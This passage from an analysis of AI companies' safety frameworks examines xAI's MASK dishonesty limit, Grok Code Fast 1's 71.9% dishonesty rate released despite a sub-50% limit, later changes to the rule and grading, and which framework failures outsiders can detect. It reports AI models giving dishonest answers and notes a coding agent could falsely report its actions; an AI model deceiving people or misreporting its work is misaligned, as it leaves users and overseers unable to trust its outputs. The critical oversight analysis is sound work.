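Weaker hacking skills are a real reason to worry less about losing control of a model. The argument about coding is less convincing. On the same card, xAI wrote that it ran the tests because people could use the model for general chat. A coding agent also edits files and runs programs, so a false report about what it has done could matter more than a false answer in a conversation. Gallagher makes a similar point about agents.

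Gallagher also describes xAI as arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but the card doesn't mention the limit. A critic's LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, more accurately notes that xAI never directly acknowledged the violation. Drew also reported it as a breach of the company's policy in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

The framework's last section offers xAI a possible defence, since it allows that the expected benefits of a particular type of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. But xAI did not weigh any benefits against the 71.9% on the card. If a company can rely on such a clause without invoking it, the limit does not bind the company.

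Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI released later, narrowly met the criterion. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives its dishonesty rate as 49% and defines the honesty score as one minus that rate, which makes it 51%. The version that answers without reasoning first also met the criterion, with a dishonesty rate of 46%. Gallagher mistakenly writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", which would have meant a dishonesty rate of 51% and a second breach.

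It passed narrowly. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, a model that lies half the time would score 49% or less more than one time in four. The result is therefore weak evidence that the true rate was below the limit. This does not make the release a violation, because xAI's rule concerned the measured rate.

xAI has since changed both the rule and the test.

| Date | Document | MASK limit or dishonesty rate |
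|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | Limit of less than 50% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 card | 71.9% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 card | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| 30 December 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Limit of less than 50% |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 card | 27% on a modified test; no rate for the multi-agent mode |
| 30 June 2026 | New version of the framework | No limit |
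| 2026 | Grok 4.5 card | 0.67% on a regraded test |

xAI (2025) wrote the December framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the limit in it. From January, then, California could have sought a penalty if xAI had released another model like Grok Code Fast 1. The rate for Grok 4.20 was well below the limit, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no figure for the mode in which several copies of the model work together. The company explained that the test interferes with the instructions each copy receives. That is a fair technical reason, but it means nobody outside xAI can tell whether this mode met the criterion.

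In the framework it adopted in June, xAI (2026) promises to assess each risk and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The framework contains no MASK limit and no explanation for the omission. SB 53 requires a company to publish its reasons for a material change, though xAI may have done so in a separate document.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls the dishonesty rate "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI also changed the grading, so that an answer no longer counts as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, because a model writing a villain's lines isn't deceiving anyone. But readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% comes from a more honest model and how much from the new grading. xAI could have shown this by publishing the result under both methods.

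### Which failures outsiders can detect

The failures in these cases are of four kinds, and public documents reveal different amounts about each.

| Failure | Examples | What readers can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger not applied | xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 | The limit and the score | Who approved the release, and why |
| Trigger reinterpreted | Google's Deep Think update; OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | The rule, some capability scores and the company's explanation | Whether the company read the rule that way before it needed to |
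| Report late | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; OpenAI's Deep Research | The dates of the release and the report | Whether staff finished the tests before the release |
| Rule changed | xAI's MASK limit; Google's trigger for reassessment; Anthropic's promise to pause | The old and new wording, if someone kept the old version | Whether the company learned something or wanted an easier rule |

A late report is the easiest failure to detect because outsiders need only compare two dates. Outsiders could tell that xAI had not applied a trigger because the company had published both a numerical threshold and a result that exceeded it. Few companies publish enough information for outsiders to make that check.

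Counting known violations is a poor way to rank companies because it penalises those that write precise rules and publish bad results, and misses any that skipped a test and said nothing. xAI deserves criticism for ignoring its limit, but also some credit for publishing the 71.9% result.

Changes to the rules are harder to judge. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The changes at Anthropic, Google and xAI fit that prediction, but the companies may have been correcting unworkable rules, as Anthropic said it was in 2024. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, so outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

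Nearly all of this evidence is text that the companies chose to publish, and campaign groups such as the Midas Project and AI Lab Watch found much of it. These groups look for violations and have little reason to report promises that companies kept. Their work is still useful because anyone can check it against the original documents, as the mistake about Grok 4.1 shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious and, according to Gallagher, found that it remains uncertain how well the frameworks work and that outsiders have so far assessed compliance only to a limited extent.
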